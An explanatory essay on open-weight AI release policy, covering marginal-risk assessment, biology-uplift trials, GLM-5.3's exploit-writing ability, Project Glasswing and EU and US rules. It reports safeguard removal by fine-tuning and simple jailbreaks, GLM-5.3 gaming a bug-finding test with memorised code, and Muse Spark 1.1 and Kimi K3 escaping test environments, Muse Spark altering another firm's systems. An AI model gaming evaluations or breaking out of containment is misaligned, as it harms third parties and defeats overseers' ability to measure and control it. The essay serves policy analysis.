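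OpenAI initially held back GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce fake news. Anyone can still download the model, but free models now write so much better that a propagandist would have no reason to choose it. Even if OpenAI could erase every copy, little would change. Any harm people did with GPT-2 while it was among the best available models would remain, but the release no longer adds to it.

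Suppose a developer publishes a model and discovers a month later that it can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. Releasing a corrected version wouldn't help, because the people the developer worries about most would keep the old one. The knowledge wouldn't go out of date as GPT-2's writing did, since the biology stays the same. The danger could grow as chips get cheaper and more people can run the model. Governments couldn't undo the release, but they could make the knowledge less useful, for instance by requiring better screening of DNA orders.

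Later models might contain the same knowledge, in which case erasing the first one would again change little. That would not be reassuring, because the danger would then have more than one source.

A developer has the most control over an open-weight model before publication, when it can still filter the training data, test which removed capabilities fine-tuning restores, and decide whether to release the weights. Researchers who study these safeguards also have to decide what to release. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but kept the documents they had filtered out private, while Maiwald and colleagues released neither their weights nor the viral data they had withheld.

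## Judging the added risk and benefit of an open release

Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer has to judge the likely harm before it publishes them. It is tempting to count everything a criminal could do with the model, but much of that may already be possible with a search engine, older software or another company's model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue for looking at the marginal risk, which is what the release adds:

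marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes the weights − expected harm if it doesn't

Suppose hackers break into 1,000 companies a year, and would break into 1,050 if a new model were released. They might use the model in 400 of those break-ins, but its marginal risk is the 50 extra break-ins, because the other 350 would have happened without it.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment into six steps:

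1. Threat: say what the misuse is, who would attempt it and what resources they have.
2. Existing risk: work out how much of this harm people can already do without open models.
3. Existing defences: list what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Evidence of added risk: compare what people can do with the model and without it.
5. Ease of defence: consider how well defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the same model.
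6. Uncertainty and assumptions: state what the answer depends on, such as how fast models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues tried this on two threats, one of which was the automated search for vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let attackers in. In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk to be low, because hackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could run the same tools first, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in automating the search with open models.

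They found a considerable marginal risk from the other threat, sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and someone with no expertise could then run it on a laptop or even a phone. A closed provider could at least try to block such requests.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, because none of the six showed by itself that open models had added to the risk. They don't say that those studies were wrong. They also admit that their own method leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet and gives no way to weigh the risks against the benefits.

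The added risk and benefit of an open release depend heavily on the baseline with which it is compared. A model might add a lot to what people can find on the internet but almost nothing to what they can do with recent open models. Another possible baseline is hosted access to the same model, which isn't necessarily safe because users sometimes bypass a provider's safeguards. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with any of these baselines.

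### When small additions accumulate

The main objection to judging releases by their marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable. If every release raises some risk by 10 per cent over the one before, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) what it was at the start. Yet each developer added only a little, and could truthfully say that similar models were already available.

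Something like this happened with hacking ability in the summer of 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. Kimi K3 came out in July and did better than GLM-5.2 on CAISI's test of building exploits, which are working attacks on a known vulnerability. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). That increase was not small, but it would look smaller measured against K3.

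Defenders of the method can reply that it gives the right answer for a single developer, because keeping a model private protects nobody if an equally capable one is already public. A government setting policy for all releases faces a different question and can use a different baseline. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly allow hypothetical baselines, so a government could compare today's risk with the risk if no developer had released an open model since, say, January 2025.

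Measuring from a fixed starting date captures the combined risk of successive releases, but it doesn't settle who should hold back. It holds the tenth developer responsible for what the first nine did, and if only the tenth stops, the risk stays almost the same. The objection is therefore a much stronger argument for common rules than for one company withholding a model that resembles its competitors'.

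A model's marginal risk can also change after its release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose improved reasoning made misuse more practical as long as people could get round its safeguards. Others could weaken those safeguards further by fine-tuning the model. The framework recommends agreeing in advance on what should trigger a new evaluation.

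### Can a model help a novice make a virus?

In biology, the usual threat is someone with little training who wants to obtain a dangerous virus. Some risk exists even without a model, because much of the relevant science is public and the screening of DNA orders, one of the defences, has many gaps, as Esvelt's test showed. Lack of laboratory skill also stops many people. To measure how much risk a model adds, researchers have to compare people who have one with similar people who don't.

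An early and much-cited experiment didn't do this. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) described a hackathon for 17 people from the Boston area, ranging from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants pretended to be terrorists and had one to three hours to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus partly because most people now have some immunity to its descendants, and they estimated about a 95 per cent chance that it would fail to spread.

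Each participant questioned two versions of Meta's Llama 2, the original and one that other people had fine-tuned for about $200 to remove its safeguards. They could also search the web. The original nearly always refused openly malicious requests, while the altered one nearly always tried to help. Nobody got all the information they needed, though one person came very close. The altered model made up facts and references, which wasted a lot of time.

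Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues objected that the study gave no evidence of marginal risk. It had no group using only the internet, where the same information was available. They also cited two 2024 trials in which people with a language model did not get significantly more of the information needed for a biological attack than people with internet access.

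The hackathon provides some evidence on a narrower question, because it compared a model with safeguards to one without them, which is roughly the difference between good hosted access and open weights. But all the participants used both versions, so we can't tell how far they would have got with only one.

Later trials did include comparison groups. For its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025), Anthropic gave small groups up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People who had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent on average, against 25 per cent for people with only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with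 only the internet (uncertainty range 2.6 to 6.9 times). Experts' results were available for four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them.

At the laboratory bench the effect was far smaller. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 novices, who spent the summer of 2025 on tasks resembling the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use language models and the others had only the internet. The researchers' main measure was how many people completed the core tasks:

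| Result | With language models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The percentages in the first row represent four people and five people, far too few to show a difference either way. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models might therefore have slightly reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

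Models clearly help beginners with questions and plans, but there is no good evidence yet that they help many beginners complete the practical work. However, the laboratory trials used models from mid-2025 or earlier. Open models trail closed ones by only months, so today's best open models are probably more capable than the ones tested.

The computer-based trial also matters for the choice of baseline. About 90 per cent of the participants with models said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. If hosted models give out this information so easily, an open model of the same ability adds less risk than the providers' official policies would suggest. The added risk could grow if providers improve their safeguards.

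### GLM-5.3 and hacking

For hacking, researchers can test a model directly. A program either breaks into the target computer or it doesn't, and nobody needs steady hands.

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. It announced the model on August 14, 2026, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It then published them under the MIT licence, which allows practically any use. The model has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so its weights take up 320 gigabytes at 8 bits each. Three H200 chips can hold them and would cost about $6 an hour to rent at the $2 per chip-hour used earlier.

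The main threat here is a criminal group that wants to attack more targets, or harder ones, than its members' skills allow. Such groups already have many tools. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers can find many of the same bugs without the most advanced models. Existing defences include software updates, monitoring and layers of security that an intruder has to get through one by one.

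Several organisations have tested what GLM-5.3 can do:

| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3's result | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai | Finding known vulnerabilities | 84.5% | Higher than Claude Fable 5 |
| Anthropic | Building complete exploits | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 (14%) for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 scenarios | 9 of 10 for GPT-6 Astra, in a different test |
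| CAISI | A range of cyber tests | Best open-weight model so far | About four months behind leading US models |

Anthropic's result caused the most alarm, because the company had allowed only selected organisations to use Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily produce a gap of four percentage points between two equally good models, so a gap of one and a half doesn't show that Mythos is better at this task. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also reports that simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

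Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells competing models and benefits if customers and governments see open ones as dangerous. But their finding that a free model was nearly as good as Anthropic's own doesn't help the company advertise its model. Other testers support parts of the account. CAISI, a US government body and so not a neutral judge of Chinese companies either, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

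Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 scenarios modelled on real incidents. Each required the model to choose a route, carry out interdependent steps and recover from failures. It completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model, and refused none. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) compares this with GPT-6 Astra's nine out of ten. The scenarios weren't identical, but the difference is big enough to suggest that building a single exploit is easier for GLM-5.3 than running a whole attack. Counting a scenario as completed after one success is also generous, since a real intruder may get caught on the first failed attempt.

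Irregular also found a reason to distrust some bug-finding scores. In another test, its researchers inserted vulnerabilities into open-source code and asked the model to find them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model used code it remembered from training in about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot an inserted fault by comparison, but it couldn't do this with a company's private code. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it may distort the models' ranking less than their scores.

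Overall, GLM-5.3 probably adds to the risk. It is much better than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits. It is weaker than hosted models at long attacks, but no provider monitors its use. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, had already argued that private copies would change cybercrime more than stronger but restricted models would. In Saxe's view, criminals could manage teams of AI agents through every stage of a break-in, in complete privacy.

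How much harm results depends on how quickly defenders respond. Their advantage is full access to their own systems, and they can run GLM-5.3 on their own code before an attacker tries. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues reached their reassuring conclusion partly by assuming that defenders would keep having better tools than attackers and would invest in using them. Selected defenders did get Mythos Preview first, and used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But flaws still have to be fixed on every affected computer, and many organisations are slow to install updates. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, the UK's AISI warned that cheap open models leave defenders less time to prepare.

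### The South Korean bank breaches

Real attacks would be better evidence than tests, and attacks in South Korea in the autumn of 2026 seemed to provide some. Hackers broke into a series of banks and other financial firms, and President Lee Jae Myung said people could now use AI "to hack with ease even without specialized skills". *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) calls this the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector.

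By October 14 the authorities had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed personal records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). The data included names, contact details and national identity numbers, but regulators had found no sign that the hackers obtained account or card numbers. The attacks may still have frightened customers. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by about 3 per cent in 11 days, from 675.5 to 655.4 trillion won.

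Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese AI tool for testing a network's defences. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports that the tool can scan for weaknesses and work out a route of attack automatically. Investigators had not identified the attacker, and regulators were still trying to determine whether one group was behind all the breaches.

ARTEX is a tool, and regulators, by Park's account, did not name the AI model behind the attacks, so the phrase "Chinese AI tool" does not establish that the hackers used GLM-5.3 or any other open model. If investigators traced the attacks to an open model, they would still have to ask whether the hackers could have managed without it. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they inspected, including missing updates and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. Hackers were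 exploiting such weaknesses long before language models existed. AI may have mattered more for the speed of the campaign than for any single break-in. For now, the breaches are weak evidence about open releases, though they do show that banks need better security.

### The benefits, by the same test

The marginal benefit of an open release is what people gain beyond what they could do with hosted models or older open ones. Supporters of open models can overstate this benefit by counting every useful thing people do with the model, the same mistake critics can make with harms.

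Cost savings are the easiest benefit to measure. GLM-5.2 could do similar work to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for roughly half the running cost, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that open models typically reached about 90 per cent of closed models' performance on benchmarks, but that closed models cost about six times as much on average and still had most of the usage. They estimated that customers could save about $25 billion a year by switching wherever an open model was both better and cheaper.

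That figure is an estimate of what people could save by switching to open models, and most hadn't switched. Some may have had good reasons, such as better support, or a closed model that worked better on their own tasks than on benchmarks. The estimate also leaves out further savings, since competition from cheap open models can lead closed providers to lower their prices for everyone.

Much independent safety research would be impossible without weights. Hossain and colleagues had to alter 21 models to test whether their safeguards survive fine-tuning, and O'Brien and colleagues let other researchers attack their filtered models. Researchers can also repeat an experiment on the same open model years later, while providers of closed models regularly retire them. Some researchers need a model without safeguards, for instance to simulate how people abuse one another online. But some questions,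 such as where a model's biases came from, also require the training data.

Evaluations of dangerous abilities also depend on access. Irregular could test GLM-5.3 because Z.ai had published its files. When CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, it used versions with their safeguards switched off, which an outsider can't get without the developer's help. An open release therefore makes a model easier to check for danger but also easier to misuse, and the harm may happen before anyone has checked it.

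Security staff also use open models. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models had declined to help, presumably because defenders' questions about an attack look much like attackers' questions. Z.ai says it used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). Some were about 40 years old. These are the developer's own figures, and the vulnerabilities remain dangerous until someone fixes them.

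The results with Mythos Preview show that defenders can also benefit greatly from a closed model if the developer gives them access. The added benefit of open weights goes mostly to those without such access, such as a small software project that no American company has invited.

Privacy is a clearer benefit, because a hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records or details of its security to another company. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes this as an attraction for security teams, but notes that they have to handle access controls, monitoring and testing themselves. People who use an open model through a hosting company don't get this benefit.

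There is less evidence that open models reduce the concentration of power. In principle, more companies can build products on them, and no single developer decides what all models may output. Kapoor and colleagues add that variety makes society less vulnerable to a fault in one widely used system. Their example is Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that caused major problems because so many computers had chips of the same few designs. But if thousands of products depend on one open model, they can also share its faults. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that open models will do much to change the chip market, which a few suppliers dominate.

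These benefits are hard to compare with the risks because they differ in kind. Suppose that open releases raised the yearly chance of a pandemic costing $10 trillion by one in 10,000. The expected cost would be $1 billion a year, small beside a possible saving of $25 billion. If they raised it by one in 100, the expected cost would be $100 billion a year, and the deaths would matter more than the money. We can't tell from the laboratory trial which of these is closer to the truth. Because nobody has measured this probability, people who agree about every published result can still disagree about whether to release a model.

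### The American decision of 2024

The US government faced this problem in 2024. President Biden had ordered the Department of Commerce to report on models with widely available weights, and one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that July. The NTIA also looked at marginal risk. It recommended that the government monitor open models without restricting them, and its reasoning went roughly as follows:

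1. The evidence doesn't show that open weights add enough risk to justify restrictions.
2. Open weights have real benefits, which restrictions would reduce.
3. The government can collect evidence and act later if the risk grows.
4. So it should monitor open models for now and keep the option of restricting them.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged open models.

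The first premise is now weaker for hacking. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had used open models to find vulnerabilities automatically. GLM-5.3 can now build complete exploits, and its safeguards do little to prevent this. No one has yet measured how much harm this causes outside tests. For biology, the NTIA's caution looks better justified because the laboratory trial found at most a modest effect, though a mistake there could do much more harm.

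The benefits still count in favour of openness, and open models have become good enough to replace closed ones in more kinds of work.

The third premise has the most serious problem. CAISI has done the monitoring the NTIA wanted, but it finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after the release, and published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, about a month after the announcement. By the time the government had its evidence, people already had copies that the government couldn't recall. Monitoring can inform a decision about the next model, but it comes too late for the current one unless the developer gives testers access before release.

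An American restriction might not have helped with these models, since the company that made them is in Beijing. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, goes further. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing their own and private companies' systems. That is a reasonable priority for hacking, where an update can fix the flaw a model found. It is less reassuring for biological viruses, because a vaccine against a new disease takes months at best.

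The NTIA's conclusion can therefore still hold for hacking, but for a different reason. In 2024 the agency advised against restrictions because it had too little evidence of added risk. By late 2026 there was considerably more evidence, and the better argument against an American ban on publication was that it wouldn't stop the models that caused the concern.

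## Rules for deciding who gets a model and when

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the weights came out, too late to inform the decision to release them. A rule that applies before publication avoids this problem. Developers and governments have used or proposed five main kinds of rules, which can be combined.

| Rule | Who decides | On what evidence | If the model fails |
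| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's choice | The developer | Its own tests, against its own standard | The developer can fix it, withhold it or publish it anyway |
| Staged release | The developer | Tests, plus what the first users find | The developer delays the next stage |
| Vetted access | The developer or a committee | Each applicant's identity, purpose and security | Only approved users get the risky abilities |
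| Testing first | A government or an independent tester | The tester's own results | The developer can ignore a voluntary test, but a government can enforce a compulsory one |
| Openness tied to safety | Whoever sets the standard, and whoever applies it | Tests of specific threats and a reasoned case for safety | Fewer people get the model, or nobody does |

### Leaving the choice to developers

In 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and tested the altered version. It published the weights after concluding that gpt-oss wasn't substantially more dangerous than models people already had.

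But as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI chose both the test and the pass mark, and nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. The pass mark also changes as existing models become more capable. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a longer paper by the same three researchers, gives another example. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but anyone could download DeepSeek's updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of ability. The index didn't measure help with weapons, so the score doesn't show that R1 was equally dangerous. Still, two companies could treat similar models very differently, and outsiders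 had no common standard for judging either decision.

### Staged and vetted access

In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step. It can start with a few users and add more, or publish a smaller version of the model first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Vetted access depends on who the user is and can last indefinitely. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, lets security professionals use the company's models without some of the safeguards that would block their work.

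The stage before a model's weights are published can be very short, and testers have to find any serious problem in that time. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service 11 days before it published the weights, and the British and American government institutes used the gap to test the model's hacking ability, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Z.ai gave selected security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3.

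Vetted users can also receive the weights themselves. Özcan and colleagues compare this with UK Biobank, which gives approved researchers access to health data if they agree to protect it. Meta vetted the researchers who received the first Llama, but someone leaked the weights within days. A safer method is a sandbox, in which researchers experiment with a model on someone else's computers without getting the weights. But the operator has to pay for the hardware and supervision, and researchers can run only the experiments the operator allows.

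### Project Glasswing

Anthropic combined staged and vetted access for Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. On April 7, 2026, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026).

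Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that after a month the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

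Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, with these results by May 22:

| Serious vulnerabilities in open-source projects | Number |
| --- | --- |
| The model's estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people so far | 1,752 |
| Real, though some were less serious | 1,587 |
| Real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
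| Patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 went to maintainers who had asked for unchecked reports, so that figure isn't simply part of the 1,094. Only 14 per cent of the reported flaws had a patch. Many reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed patches that nobody announced. But maintainers, who are often volunteers, were also overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The Glasswing partners initially agreed to keep their findings confidential. In May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*, Anthropic relaxed those terms, allowing organisations outside the project to learn from the findings.

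On June 2 Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations, from more than 15 countries, would join Project Glasswing. They included providers of power, water and health care, and each had to meet security requirements first. The company predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on August 28. If that model counts as comparable, the first partners had a head start of 143 days, and the June group had at most 87. Software companies customarily keep a new flaw secret for up to 90 days while they prepare a patch, so the June group had less than one full patching period.

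Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, consider GLM-5.3 comparable to Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, rates it equal to the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which predate Mythos Preview. By that measure, the head start hadn't ended in August. The two views may be compatible, since GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits but was weaker than leading closed models at long attacks.

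Glasswing clearly gave defenders useful work to do before attackers had an open model of this kind, but how many attacks it prevented is much harder to say. It also left Anthropic to choose whose software mattered most. Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too, and that a few closed companies shouldn't control them. Anthropic did scan open-source projects on behalf of their developers, but a maintainer with GLM-5.3 doesn't have to wait for Anthropic to choose their project.

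### Tying openness to demonstrated safety

Özcan and colleagues want access to depend on how safe a developer can show its model to be. They don't specify thresholds or a fixed number of tiers, but their scheme would work roughly like this:

1. Government testing institutes and specialists, for instance in biosecurity, describe specific threats and set limits on how much a model may add to each.
2. Before release, evaluators test the model against those threats.
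3. The developer makes a safety case, which consists of precise claims about the model's safety, evidence for them and an argument that connects the two.
4. If the risk is low, the developer can publish the weights. If the model exceeds a limit but has clear scientific value, only verified researchers get it, either as a download or in a sandbox. If no form of access is safe enough, the developer keeps it private.
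5. Evaluators reconsider the decision as safeguards and society's defences improve.

For GLM-5.3, the relevant threat might be a criminal group that can't write its own exploits. Evaluators would have to test the model without its safeguards, since the group could remove them. The safety case would need to show that the model added little to what the group could already do. That would be difficult, because Z.ai reports in the model card that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2.

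GLM-5.3 would therefore probably fail the test for open weights, though its value to defenders is a good reason not to withhold it completely. Giving the weights to verified researchers would be risky because someone could easily carry them out on a portable drive. KIberblick puts the smallest practical version at 217 gigabytes. A hosted service for approved users, much like Project Glasswing, would be safer.

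Such a service would be hard to run at the scale defenders need. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers to need the most advanced cyber tools. With that many users, some would probably misuse the model or lend their access to someone else, even if the operator checked every user carefully.

It is also unclear how long GLM-5.3 should stay restricted. If another developer published an equally capable model, evaluators could relax the restriction, but the least cautious developer would in effect have decided for everyone. A shared standard works only if most of the leading developers follow it, and Z.ai had no legal duty to follow this one. China's rules for generative AI deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, according to Özcan and colleagues.

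### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, including developers outside the EU who offer their models there. The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

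The Act exempts some open models from part of this:

| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Open model that qualifies | Any model with "systemic risk" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Have a policy for respecting copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
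| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. These conditions are easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition, because the developer doesn't have to publish its training code. But the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude models that developers charge for and models whose licences require some users to get a separate commercial agreement. Kimi K3's licence requires this of large hosting businesses, so the model probably doesn't qualify.

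Sources disagree on whether GLM-5.3 has the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says it does, while KIberblick says it doesn't.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which in the Act means that their abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk if it is capable enough.

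The rule of thumb for training compute shows which open models this affects:

- The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took 6 × 7 billion × 5.93 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, a fortieth of the threshold.
- DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations in pre-training, just under the threshold. The Act also counts later training, so the full total is probably over it.
- Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would pass the threshold after 16 trillion tokens, about half as many as DeepSeek used.

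The biggest open models therefore face largely the same duties as closed ones. Compute is only a rough guide to danger, though, and a smaller model trained specifically for hacking could fall below the threshold.

Under the Act, developers assess their own models and don't need permission to release them. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself and order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much less useful once people have downloaded the weights.

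A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers comply. Özcan and colleagues note that, because an open model is hard to monitor after release, the code emphasises safeguards before release, documentation and warnings to later users. Someone who alters the model usually takes on none of the original developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, they do so only if the alteration uses more than about a third as much compute as the original training, far more than it takes to remove safeguards.

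### The American review

In the United States, President Trump ordered a voluntary review on June 2, 2026. He had planned to sign a broader order in May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), rejects "overly burdensome regulation".

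Trump's executive order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before a wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

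No company needs a permit, so a bad result doesn't automatically stop a release. The government could use the time to warn the owners of vulnerable systems or pressure the developer. That pressure may be considerable, since the government has used an export-control order to suspend access to two of Anthropic's models.

On August 4 officials presented the resulting framework to AI companies at the White House but didn't publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Fortune (2026) reported that the public didn't know the thresholds or which "trusted partners" would get early access. A small company therefore can't easily tell whether the framework will cover its next model.

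The framework leaves out open-weight models, although officials told the companies they were considering adding them, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. One practical reason is that the scheme is voluntary, and Washington can't expect Chinese developers to cooperate. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This reason doesn't apply to open models from American companies.

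Early access would be especially useful for open models. With 30 days' notice, CAISI could have finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 before anyone outside Z.ai had the weights.

### MacCarthy's case for including open models

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues against the exclusion. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, reasons roughly as follows:

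1. Developers should reduce the foreseeable risks of their models' ordinary use.
2. Open models pose the same kinds of risk in ordinary use as closed ones.
3. Publishing the weights is a separate business decision, which doesn't make those risks smaller.
4. So if the government reviews how developers of closed models reduce risk, it should review developers of open ones too.

The evidence for the second premise includes several failures during tests. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because a testing company had misconfigured its test environment, and the model then altered another company's systems. Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, but it didn't break into anyone else's site. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it would make no sense to exempt that version from the tests its predecessor should pass just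 because its weights would be public.

Critics object that such a review would be pointless because evaluators might approve a model with its safeguards in place, but a criminal would use a version without them. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked an altered Chinese open model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and received an answer.

MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them, or get round them by distilling the model into another one, and that the possibility of removal is no reason to leave safeguards out. This is true, but the comparison understates the risk of open models. A company that hosts a model can refuse a suspicious fine-tuning job, and a distilled model is usually weaker than the original, whereas nobody can stop someone who has the weights from removing the safeguards.

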